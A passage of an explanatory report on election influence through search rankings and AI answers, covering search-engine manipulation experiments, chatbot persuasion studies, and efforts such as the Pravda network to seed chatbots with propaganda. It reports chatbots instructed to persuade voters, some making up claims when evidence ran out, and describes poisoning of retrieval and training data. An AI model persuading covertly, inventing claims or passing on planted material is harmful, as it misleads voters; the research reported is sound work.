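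The Conservatives paid Google to promote the site. First Draft's *Political campaigners wage war with websites ahead of UK election* (2019) reported that someone who searched for "Labour" that day could find it at the top of the page. The party also bought advertisements with titles such as "Corbyn's Labour manifesto", after Labour's leader, Jeremy Corbyn. Google marked paid listings with the word "Ad" at the time. The site carried the line "A website by the Conservative Party" at the top, but users saw it only after clicking. Before that, the title and the web address both suggested that the site was Labour's.

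Google first responded that this was "a paid-for advert by a verified political advertiser", according to The Daily Dot (2019). It added that it would not check every claim in political advertisements. The day before Labour's launch, Google had announced a new policy banning demonstrably false claims that could significantly undermine participation or trust in elections. The policy also stopped campaigns from targeting people by political affiliation or voter records, as Euronews (2019) reported. Limits on targeting do little to prevent this tactic, because people identify themselves as the audience when they search for "Labour".

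Google also prohibited advertisements and destinations that deceive users, and listed "fake documents" among the things advertisers could not promote. Stone (2019), in *Google bans eight different Tory election adverts as disinformation concerns mount*, found in the company's public records that it had eventually removed eight Conservative advertisements, six of them from the day of Labour's launch. Google would not disclose what the eight contained or why it had removed them. It had already told Stone that it had taken down one Conservative advertisement in error.

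The timing suggests that Google objected to something about the manifesto advertisements, but it can't have objected to all of them. Stone found that the advertisement "Corbyn's Labour manifesto" was still up, as were others that promised Labour's policies on Brexit, education and defence. All of these led to Conservative pages.

Nobody published figures for how many people clicked on the advertisements or what they believed afterwards. First Draft counted more than 11,400 shares of the site on Facebook, but many may have come from people complaining about it. Google's records of political spending were also unreliable. One report put Labour's spending over a fortnight early in the campaign at £50, when an earlier report had put it at £63,900, according to Research Live's *Google looks into political ad spend misreporting*.

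After the election, Britain's Electoral Commission and the Electoral Reform Society, a campaign group, called for all online campaign advertisements to name whoever was promoting and paying for them (Electoral Reform Society, *New report shows why Britain's campaign rules need an overhaul*). This would help with anonymous advertising, but the Conservatives had named themselves on their site, and the deception came from the address and the title.

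Labour seems to have tried a milder version of the tactic before the 2024 election. LabourList (2024) reported findings by the advertising monitor Who Targets Me that the party had apparently bought Google advertisements on the words "Tory manifesto" and aimed them at 414 postcode areas in 173 constituencies. Buying a rival's name is ordinary competition as long as the advertisement makes clear which party placed it.

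### The Harris campaign's rewritten headlines

In August 2024 Kamala Harris's Democratic presidential campaign ran search advertisements that linked to real news articles but carried headlines and descriptions written by the campaign. Axios' *Harris campaign's Google ads rewrite news headlines* (2024) found that the campaign had done this with nearly a dozen news companies since 3 August, including CNN, Time, CBS News and a local radio station in North Dakota.

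One of the advertisements, headlined "VP Harris Fights Abortion Bans - Harris Defends Repro Freedom", linked to a Guardian article. The text below the headline called Harris a champion of reproductive freedom who would stop Donald Trump's abortion bans. Another, headlined "Harris Will Lower Health Costs", linked to a story from the public broadcaster NPR. The campaign did not change the articles themselves.

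These advertisements carried more disclosure than most search advertisements. Google marked them "Sponsored", and they included the words "Paid for by Harris for President", according to The Washington Times (2024). Some appeared in Google's public advertisement library without the required disclosure, but Google told Axios that this was a technical fault in the library.

Google's rules required election advertisers to verify their identity and show who had paid, but did not stop them from writing their own headlines for other people's articles. Google said that the advertisements complied, that linking to news sites was fairly common among advertisers, and that the "Sponsored" label made the advertisements easy to distinguish from search results. The surveys of ordinary users make that last claim hard to accept. Facebook had taken a stricter view in 2017, when it stopped advertisers from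 editing the text of news links.

The publishers had not known about the practice. The Guardian said it would ask Google for more information because it needed to ensure that others used its brand appropriately and with permission. The campaign had linked to an Associated Press (AP) article under a headline about lower costs and higher wages, and the AP said that nobody should misrepresent its journalism. WHYY's *They look like — and link to — real news articles* (2024) reported that Jane Kirtley, who teaches media ethics at the University of Minnesota, doubted that many people would click through and thought they might take the campaign's words for a quotation from the article.

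Republicans objected as well. Trump questioned whether the advertisements were legal, although Axios' *Trump hits Harris over ads that rewrite news headlines* (2024) noted that they broke no rules. Congressman Lance Gooden (2024) wrote to Google's chief executive that they falsely suggested endorsements from major publications. Trump's campaign was not running such advertisements, but two other Republicans, Brian Kemp and Marsha Blackburn, had used similar ones in primary elections. The Harris campaign said it had no plans to stop running its advertisements.

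The Guardian and AP advertisements had reached at most a tiny part of Pennsylvania's electorate when WHYY published its report. They appeared only in that swing state, and Google had shown each of them fewer than 2,000 times. These figures count showings rather than clicks, and some people may have seen the same advertisement more than once. The other advertisements would add to the total.

### Whether payment affected the unpaid results

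There is no evidence that either campaign's money changed how Google ranked unpaid pages. A small hidden bonus is still possible, since Brin and Page were right that outsiders would struggle to detect one. But Google would have had little financial reason to favour political advertisers. According to Stone, all the British parties together spent £358,800 on Google advertisements between March and the end of November 2019, which is very little for a company of Google's size.

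Payment did change the order in which people saw results, because sponsored results usually appear above unpaid ones. Lewandowski and colleagues cite a small study from 2006 in which unpaid results made up only 40% of the results visible without scrolling. A party's site can therefore rank first among the unpaid results and still appear below its opponent's advertisement. The party may then buy advertisements on its own name, as the airline in Brin and Page's example did.

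Advertising might also raise a page's unpaid ranking indirectly. Nahema Marchal, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told First Draft that search engines treat visits as a sign of authenticity, so a mock campaign site could rise as people visit and share it. She had in mind a site imitating Joe Biden's presidential campaign, which for a time earlier in 2019 ranked above the real campaign's site in Google's results. Its creator, a Trump campaign operative, said he made it in his spare time with his own money. Nobody seems to have checked whether the Conservatives' advertisements similarly raised their site's unpaid ranking.

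There is much better evidence that people mistake advertisements for unpaid results. A more noticeable label would help with that, and might have made some people suspicious of the Conservatives' site. It would help less with the Harris advertisements, because a reader could notice the word "Sponsored", understand that the campaign had paid, and still believe the Guardian had written the headline. The recognition studies did not test for that mistake.

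## Experiments on whether search rankings and AI answers change votes

Bloggers got hostile articles onto the first page of Google's results, and the Conservatives bought a place above the unpaid results, but nobody could tell whether either tactic changed any votes. People who search for a candidate differ from people who don't, and they hear about the election from many other sources. Experimenters can account for both problems by deciding at random who sees what, then asking everyone how they would vote.

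These experiments tested different kinds of influence, though people often discuss them as if they were the same. In some, researchers ranked almost every page that favoured one candidate above the pages that favoured the other. In others, they instructed a chatbot to argue for one side. An outside campaign can rarely do either. Usually the most it can do is get one of its pages retrieved, which might change a sentence or two of an AI answer.

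### The 2015 search engine experiments

Psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson coined the term "search engine manipulation effect" in a 2015 paper. Epstein reprinted the paper in *America's Digital Shield* (2023) as part of his testimony to the US Senate. Epstein and Robertson built a mock search engine called Kadoodle and filled it with 30 real search results about Australia's 2010 election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. They chose a foreign election so that American participants would start out undecided.

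In each of the first three experiments, 102 people in San Diego read short biographies of the candidates, rated them and said whom they would vote for. They then searched for up to 15 minutes and answered the same questions again. Everyone could open the same 30 pages, and only the order of the results differed. One randomly chosen group saw the pages favouring Gillard first and those favouring Abbott last. Another group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither candidate.

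Epstein and Robertson summarised the results with a measure they called vote manipulation power (VMP). They counted how many people in the two biased groups supported the candidate whom their own group's ranking favoured, both before the search (x) and after it (x′). Then

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Each group in the first experiment had 34 people. Before searching, 8 people in the pro-Gillard group chose Gillard and 23 in the pro-Abbott group chose Abbott, so x was 31. After searching, the numbers were 22 and 24, so x′ was 46. The VMP was therefore (46 − 31)/31, or 48.4%.

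About a quarter of the people in the biased groups noticed the bias. In the next two experiments, the researchers disguised it by moving one result that favoured the other candidate onto the first page. When they put that result in third place, nobody showed any sign of noticing the bias. The researchers probably missed some people who noticed, because they asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" participants.

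They then repeated the third experiment online with 2,100 Americans. The fifth experiment took place in India during the 2014 national election, with 2,150 undecided voters who had not yet voted. It had no control group. Each of its three groups saw a ranking that favoured one of the main candidates, Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi.

| Experiment | People in biased groups | Supported the favoured candidate before | After | VMP | Net gain as a share of the biased groups |
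|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22.1% |
| San Diego, light disguise | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 27.9% |
| San Diego, stronger disguise | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16.2% |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| India | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6% |

The effect was much smaller in India, probably because voters there already knew the candidates. They rated their familiarity with each one at about 8 out of 10, while the Americans rated their familiarity with the Australian candidates below 2. In the American online experiment, the VMP was also lower among people who knew more about the candidates (19.3%) than among those who knew little (38.7%).

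### What the percentages mean

In a two-candidate race, the VMP is roughly twice the share of voters who changed their minds, though many readers took it to be that share. The figure is doubled because the measure divides the favoured candidates' gains by the number of people who already supported them, which is only about half of the people in the biased groups. In *Watching the watchers*, published by AlgorithmWatch, Zweig also objected that the measure adds together the gains from opposite manipulations, although a real manipulator would favour only one candidate. In India, the favoured candidate gained between 2% and 4% of the group. With three candidates, the measure can exceed 100%, as Zweig showed with an invented example.

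Epstein does not seem to have replied to Zweig directly, but a later explanation of the VMP is consistent with this objection. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) explains that if 100 undecided voters would otherwise split evenly, a VMP of 39% means that about 19.5 of them change sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the favoured candidate ends up about 39 points ahead. The VMP is therefore a reasonable estimate of the change in the lead, but it is about twice the share of voters who switch.

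Zweig also criticised the researchers for leaving the control group out of the calculation. In the American online experiment, Gillard gained 6 percentage points in that group, perhaps because the pages contained better arguments for her. With this gain taken into account, the pro-Gillard ranking raised Gillard's vote by about 18 points and the pro-Abbott ranking raised Abbott's by about 19. The correction makes the two effects nearly equal but hardly changes their average.

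The famous figures were higher. Epstein and Robertson wrote in their abstract that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences "by 20% or more", and by much more in some groups. Zweig traced the 20% to the Indian experiment, where excluding the 56 people who turned against the favoured candidate raises the VMP from 10.6% to 19.8%. Epstein and Robertson argued that a search company would avoid showing biased rankings to such people. However, they identified these people only after seeing how they reacted, while a company would have to predict their reactions.

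Epstein has also often cited a figure of 80%, which was the VMP among moderate Republicans in the American online experiment. Zweig mistakenly attributed it to the Indian one. The researchers compared many subgroups, which is likely to produce a few extreme results by chance. Nevertheless, *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper from Epstein's group, describes the original study as showing that biased results can shift the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters".

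### Why the results do not predict elections

Epstein and Robertson also estimated the largest winning margin that a search company could overturn in a two-candidate race:

W = i × u × VMP

Here i is the share of voters with internet access and u is the share of those voters who are undecided. If i is 80%, u is 10% and the VMP is 25%, the company could overturn a lead of 2% of the vote.

Epstein (2016), in *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections*, went further and wrote that Google had already been determining the outcomes of more than 25% of the world's national elections. The 2015 paper had noted that nearly a quarter of national elections have margins below 3%. That shows how many elections are close enough for a small bias to matter, but not that Google's rankings were biased in any of them or that voters shifted as the formula predicts.

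The formula assumes that the VMP would be the same in a real campaign, and there are good reasons to doubt this. The participants' only sources of information during the experiment were Kadoodle and the short biographies, while real voters also see advertisements, news and arguments from both sides. The researchers had paid the participants to study the candidates, and asked about their vote immediately afterwards. The Americans could not vote in the Australian election, so they had little reason to resist changing their minds. The Indian participants were living through a real campaign, and the effect on them was the smallest of the five.

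Epstein and Robertson conceded that the effect might last only a short time, but argued that a company could strengthen it by showing voters biased rankings repeatedly over weeks or months. Epstein's group later reported in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* that shifts grew with repeated exposure. This makes a lasting effect more plausible, but repeating biased material in an experiment is different from repeating it while an opponent is campaigning.

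The basic finding that the order of results can change opinions has held up better. According to *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, other experiments have partially or fully replicated it several times. But only the search company can reorder all 30 results. The bloggers of 2006 mostly tried to get one article per candidate onto the first page. Real searches for candidates' names also usually return the candidates' own sites and Wikipedia near the top. No one has shown that moving a single page has an effect nearly as large as the one in these experiments.

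### Warnings and alternating results

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested whether warnings could protect people from biased rankings. In the days before Britain's 2015 general election, they recruited 3,600 participants online, mostly Americans, and gave them 30 search results about David Cameron and Ed Miliband. A third of participants saw no warning. Another third saw a banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured. The rest saw the banner and a mark beside each result showing which candidate that page favoured.

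The VMP was 39.0% without a warning, 22.1% with the banner and 13.8% with the banner and the marks. People who saw the marks opened more of the lower-ranked pages, which may explain why the marks reduced the VMP further. Only alternating pages favouring Cameron with pages favouring Miliband removed the effect.

Noticing the bias did not protect participants who saw no warning. Those who noticed it had a VMP of 67.9%, compared with 36.8% for those who did not. Epstein's group has suggested that people trust search rankings so much that they take bias as a sign that the favoured candidate is better. Among participants who saw the banner, those who showed awareness of the bias shifted somewhat less towards the favoured candidate than those who did not.

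Such warnings would be harder to provide in a real election. The researchers knew which way each ranking leaned because they had designed it, and four people had rated the pages in advance. On a real search engine, someone would have to rate new pages every day, and the campaigns would dispute the ratings. Alternating results is also harder in a race with several candidates, or when one side has published much more than the other.

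*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some participants read a general warning before a conversation with a chatbot that tried to change their views. In one experiment, researchers also told some participants about the chatbot's specific motives. The main finding was that warning people helped protect them against persuasion. A general warning is easier to provide than the 2017 banner because nobody has to decide in advance which side an answer favours.

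### Single answers from search boxes and voice assistants

Google began showing short answers above its search results in 2014, well before its AI summaries. In 2022, Epstein and colleagues studied such answers in three experiments with 1,736 American participants. They called the influence of these answers the "answer bot effect".

In their first experiment, adding an answer box to a biased ranking raised the VMP from 44.1% to 48.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but people clicked on about a fifth fewer results. In the second experiment, the results alternated between Gillard and Abbott, and only the box was biased. The VMP was 38.6%.

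The boxes were much blunter than a typical AI answer. One began with the claim that "Julia Gillard is the better candidate" and then criticised Abbott. Participants changed their votes, but their ratings of the candidates' trustworthiness and likeability did not change significantly. The researchers attributed this to how little information the boxes contained. People with no real preference may also have followed the recommendation or guessed what the experimenters wanted.

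In the third experiment, 1,138 people chose questions about two more recent Australian candidates, Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, and heard a simulated voice assistant answer. Many of the answers were almost identical for the two sides, with only the names swapped. For example, one group heard that Morrison wanted closer relations with the United States while Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China, and another heard the opposite. The VMP was 43.8% after one answer, 59.5% after four and 65.8% after six. It was 50.0% when the second of six answers favoured the other candidate.

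These results suggest that people who know nothing about two candidates rely heavily on what an assistant tells them. The researchers calculated that if biased answers reached 15 million undecided Americans, they could shift more than 2.9 million votes. But the estimate assumes that every assistant favours the same candidate and that Americans know as little about their own candidates as they do about Australia's.

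### Chatbots instructed to persuade

Two large studies in late 2025 tested conversations with modern AI systems. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises one of them, which Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot instructed to persuade them to support Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations moved people about 2 to 3 points towards the chatbot's candidate on a 0-to-100 scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was strongest among people who initially opposed that candidate.

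A 3-point move on this scale does not mean that 3% of voters switched, because someone who goes from 20 to 23 still prefers the same candidate. Vargiu and Nai point out that the effect is nevertheless larger than the average effect of political advertising, which they estimate changes vote choices by less than one percentage point.

Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the shifts were larger in Canada and Poland, and largest in Massachusetts, where about 500 people discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. As in Epstein's experiments, people seem easier to persuade when they have thought less about the choice, and most Americans already had firm opinions about Trump.

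The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), covered political issues instead of candidates. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one or more of 707 issues. Conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. Under typical conditions, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale, and the most persuasive combination of methods would have moved them an estimated 15.9 points.

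Giving the models personal information about the user, so that they could tailor their arguments, added less than half a point to the effect. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, but it also made the models less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o received that instruction, fact-checking rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told Scientific American that a model that runs out of good evidence "has to start grasping at straws and making up claims".

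The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed one model to invent information, it did not become more persuasive. The number of claims mattered, whether or not they were true. In the Nature study, most claims were accurate, but chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate ones in every country.

A conversation also differs from the short text that most people get from an AI search. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message that participants could not reply to, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, so the benefit of conversation may depend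 on the setting.

All of these models had instructions to persuade. In the Nature study, participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a candidate expects information and may be less sceptical, but the chatbot normally has no instruction to take a side.

Most of this research measures opinions or stated preferences, which may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations had sizeable effects on behaviour, including signing petitions. This is a stronger result than a change on a rating scale, but signing a petition takes less effort than voting, and people can do it immediately after the conversation.

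### Ordinary questions and AI search summaries

The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* studies more ordinary chatbot use around Britain's 2024 general election. In a survey of 2,499 adults, 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had sought information relevant to their vote from a chatbot.

The institute's researchers then asked 2,858 people whether they believed true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. Participants researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the claims again. Their knowledge of those two topics improved by almost exactly the same amount with either tool, even when the chatbots had instructions to be more persuasive.

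This is good evidence that using a chatbot does not usually leave people misinformed. It is weaker evidence about votes, because an answer can be accurate and still favour one side by leaving things out. It also doesn't show the effect of planted pages, because nobody had planted any for the chatbots to find.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to an ordinary AI search. Its 2,004 participants saw mock search pages on four disputed health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one at the top or in the middle of the page that emphasised either benefits or harms.

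Summaries emphasising benefits and those emphasising harms each moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person who read a summary emphasising benefits would have a more favourable attitude than about 60% of those who saw no summary. Summaries at the top of the page had a somewhat larger effect on attitudes. Only the summaries emphasising harms clearly changed people's support for policies or what they intended to do. People who trusted AI more were generally easier to influence.

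The effect might be smaller in an election, since many voters already know the candidates and identify with a party. The researchers also slanted the whole summary. If one outside page adds an accusation to an otherwise balanced answer, readers see a much smaller amount of biased material, and the rest of the answer may contradict it.

### The argument that the fears are overblown

The UK AI Security Institute concluded that worries about chatbots' effect on elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". There is a good case for this. Campaigns already spend heavily on persuasion but change few votes, because voters have settled loyalties and hear from both sides. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged that people may not voluntarily have long, demanding political conversations with an AI outside a paid survey. If they don't, the largest effects found in the laboratory will rarely occur outside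 it.

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined records of real conversations and found that people mostly use AI for practical help with politics and government, such as dealing with official documents. Information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of users' political messages. But a manipulated page could reach voters when they seek information, so these records are better evidence against fears of persuasive chatbots than against fears of planted information.

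None of these experiments measured how many votes one planted page could change, but a rough calculation shows what the number depends on. Suppose 13% of voters consult a chatbot about an election, as in the British survey, and a planted claim reaches one in ten of them and changes the vote of one in fifty who read it. The last two figures are invented. The claim would then change 26 votes in every 100,000. If all 26 switched from one candidate to the other, the lead would change by 0.052 percentage points, about a fifth of the 0.24% margin in the Australian election that Epstein and Robertson used.

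## Government-backed efforts to shape search results and chatbot answers

A single planted page would probably change very few votes, but governments can publish many. Some own news agencies that publish in many languages, and others pay contractors to run websites for months or years. Researchers know much more about how often this material appears in search results and chatbot answers than about whether it changes anyone's opinion.

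### Chinese state media in search results on Xinjiang and COVID-19

*Winning the Web* (Brandt, Schafer and colleagues, 2022), a report from the Brookings Institution and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, two research organisations in Washington, examined search results for 12 terms. Seven terms concerned Xinjiang, the region where China has interned large numbers of Uyghurs, and five concerned the pandemic. The researchers recorded the top results on Google Search, Google News, Bing Search, Bing News and YouTube every day from 1 November 2021 to 28 February 2022. Of the 70,042 results, 16% came from outlets backed by the Chinese government.

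The share of results from state media varied widely by type of search. It was 25% on both Google News and YouTube and 18% on Bing News, but only 8% on Google Search and 5% on Bing Search. The search term also mattered. This table shows the number of days, out of 120, on which state media appeared among the top results for seven of the terms.

| Search term | News search | Web search | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
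| Xinjiang | 106 | 0 | 118 |
| Uyghur | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Adrian Zenz | 119 | 120 | 118 |
| Xinjiang debunked | 120 | 120 | 118 |
| Fort Detrick | 57 | 21 | 118 |
| Unit 731 | 120 | 0 | 117 |
| EVALI virologist | 2 | 111 | 23 |

Chinese outlets often attack Adrian Zenz, an anthropologist who studies Xinjiang. They have also baselessly presented Fort Detrick, an American military laboratory, as the source of COVID-19. They tied that story to Unit 731, a Japanese biological weapons unit in the Second World War, and to EVALI, a lung injury caused by vaping.

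Brandt and colleagues think news searches favour recent articles, which state outlets supply steadily. Web searches favour established pages. Many such pages exist about Unit 731, but hardly any existed for "EVALI virologist", a phrase that Chinese state media had promoted, so that phrase worked like a data void. State media supplied about 21% of the results for the Xinjiang terms and under 8% for the pandemic terms. Other publishers had covered the pandemic much more, and search companies had worked hard to keep health misinformation out of their results, but the researchers could not tell which explained the gap.

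News searches for "Xinjiang" returned state media on 88% of days, but this does not show that anyone manipulated the rankings. The researchers classified results by publisher, not by content, and Chinese outlets can be expected to write often about a Chinese region. Ordinary web searches for the same word returned no state media on any of the 120 days. Most AI systems probably depend more on web search than on news search or YouTube, so the 5% and 8% figures are the better guide to what they would retrieve.

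High rankings did not always bring a large audience. One video suggesting that the coronavirus might have come from Fort Detrick was YouTube's first search result 78 times but had fewer than 27,000 views.

The researchers also found 19 outlets in 16 countries that had republished Chinese state articles under the same headlines. Counting them would have raised the total by nearly 10%. One such article, in Finland's Helsinki Times, appeared in web searches for "Xinjiang debunked" on 119 of the 120 days. A reader who checked the publisher's name would have thought the article was Finnish, and an AI system that rates pages by publisher could misclassify it in the same way.

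### The Pravda network and the seeding hypothesis

Chinese state media publish for human readers, though few people read some of their articles. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites unconnected to the newspaper Pravda, has so few readers that some researchers think its articles are meant for machines.

The network had about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. That is nearly 10,000 a day. The sites copy and translate almost all their material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Decoder, a technology news site, cited traffic estimates of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites.

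In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that the network was aiming to influence chatbots rather than to persuade individuals, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported. The group called this LLM grooming, another name for seeding.

The case for seeding rests only on the sites' behaviour, which also fits less ambitious explanations. Automatic translation is cheap, so a network can publish millions of articles without much of a plan for them. Contractors may also want large numbers to show whoever pays them. Researchers have found that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

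DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that an investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst found Pravda links in Wikipedia's source lists, in the notes that users of X attach to misleading posts, and in chatbot answers. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Pravda pages were in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training. The pages are therefore available for training, but this does not show that any company kept them when it filtered the archive, or that they changed what a model tells people.

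### Why audits of chatbots disagree

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, published the first widely reported test of the network's influence. It asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, about 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. According to The Decoder, the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%.

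Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern. They asked each question four times in each city because chatbots' answers vary. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers cited a Pravda site to support a false claim.

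The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, for asking obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim even though they had flagged it as disinformation. The last criticism is hard to assess. NewsGuard counted debunkings separately, but without its rules outsiders cannot check how it scored an answer that repeated a claim and then expressed doubt.

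The Harvard study's own data show how much the choice of questions matters. Each question produced 32 answers.

- Three questions covered broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked. None of their 96 answers cited Pravda.
- Five questions came from NewsGuard's report. Of their 160 answers, 14 (9%) cited Pravda.
- Five questions closely matched very specific Pravda stories, some of them about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Of their 160 answers, 20 (12.5%) cited Pravda.

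The researchers would have reported a citation rate of zero if they had asked only broad questions, and 12.5% if they had asked only very specific ones. Results also varied within a group. The researchers' appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), shows that NewsGuard's question about whether Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, led to no Pravda citations.

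The choice of chatbot mattered just as much, so an average across the four describes none of them well. Almost all of the 34 Pravda citations came from Copilot. If all of them did, Copilot cited the network in about a third of its 104 answers, and the other three chatbots never cited it. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood.

The measured failure rate depends on how answers are scored. If NewsGuard had counted every answer that did not debunk the story as a failure, its rate would have been 51.7% instead of 33.5%. In the Harvard study, 30 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda did not use it to support the false claim. About two-thirds of those 30 warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation. The rest presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which treats an invented story as a matter of honest disagreement.

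The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, reported a much higher figure, with state-aligned sources appearing in 57% of answers. In October and November 2025, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the conflict over Taiwan, ending each one with "Cite your sources."

| Test | Chatbots | Questions | What the researchers counted | Rate |
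|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, published March 2025 | 10 | About 15 false Pravda stories | Answers repeating the story | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 13 on false Kremlin claims | Answers supporting the claim | 5% |
| The same answers | 4 | The same 13 | Answers citing a Pravda site | 8% |
| FDD, October–November 2025 | 3 | About 180 on three conflicts | Answers citing any state-aligned source | 57% |

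The 57% measures how often chatbots rely on state-backed publishers, and it covers many more publishers than the 8%. The top sources included Pravda, Qatar-funded Al Jazeera and Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu. Al Jazeera and Anadolu report from the Middle East, so a chatbot told to cite sources about Gaza could hardly avoid them. An answer that relies on state-backed publishers may still be accurate.

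The NewsGuard and Harvard studies, which found rates of 33.5% and 5%, are closer in design, and differences in questions, chatbots and scoring probably explain much of the gap. Timing may also have contributed. NewsGuard's report drew wide coverage in March, and articles debunking the 15 false stories in it would have given chatbots better pages to retrieve by late April. AI companies may also have blocked some of the sites.

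Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids, not grooming, explained the Pravda citations. They have good evidence that the network did not change what chatbots say about the war in general, because answers to the broad questions showed no sign of it. But the two explanations are compatible. A network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many data voids whether or not it aims at them, and a chatbot that cites one of those articles has still passed on planted material. The researchers accept that a campaign could target particular voids but doubt that Pravda does, because it translates everything regardless of what other outlets have covered.

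Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, similarly distinguishes between chatbots accidentally picking up a widely copied falsehood and deliberate attempts to corrupt them. A reader gets the same false answer either way, but the remedies differ, because blocking a network that spreads falsehoods doesn't fill a data void, a topic on which little reliable information is available.

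The Harvard study is also small. Its 416 answers came from 13 questions, so replacing two or three questions could have changed the percentages considerably. The chatbots it tested are now several generations old, and later tests have covered other subjects. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, collected 2,400 answers from six newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each of ten American states, it asked 15 ordinary questions about voting and five about disputed claims, in English and Spanish. This tests whether chatbots give voters correct information, not whether the Pravda network's material has reached the chatbots. ISD adds that its earlier research had shown that hostile groups could influence chatbots through data voids, which is also the Harvard study's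 explanation of how the material gets in.

### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

Researchers have to guess at the Pravda network's purpose, but Israel's is on the public record because American law requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register and file their contracts.

In September 2025 Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign for much of its length, registered a company called Clock Tower X to work for Israel. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) described the contract, whose stated purpose was a national campaign against antisemitism. At least 80% of the content had to suit young audiences, and the paid advertising had to be shown at least 50 million times a month. The company also had to create "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

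According to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, Parscale later confirmed that he was using websites to influence both search results and chatbots. The contract also required monthly SEO campaigns, and Israel would judge the company's work partly by "sentiment movement" among the people it reached.

The contract's price has risen several times. It began at $6 million, and an update in December raised it to $9 million, as Shaw (2026) reported in *How Trump’s Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran*. By May 2026 the company had received more than $15 million. A June filing by Clock Tower X (2026) listed seven monthly payments of $4.5 million from April to October, totalling $31.5 million. Adding that to the earlier $15 million gives $46.5 million, the figure Drop Site News reported in July.

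Much of this money paid for things other than trying to influence chatbots. The June filing describes all seven payments as "Digital Advertising", but The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) found that Clock Tower X had passed $13 million to other firms. About $6 million went to a company that sends persuasive text messages written by AI, and just under $5 million to a firm that handled media placement, consulting, polling and advertising. The websites' share of the $46.5 million is unclear.

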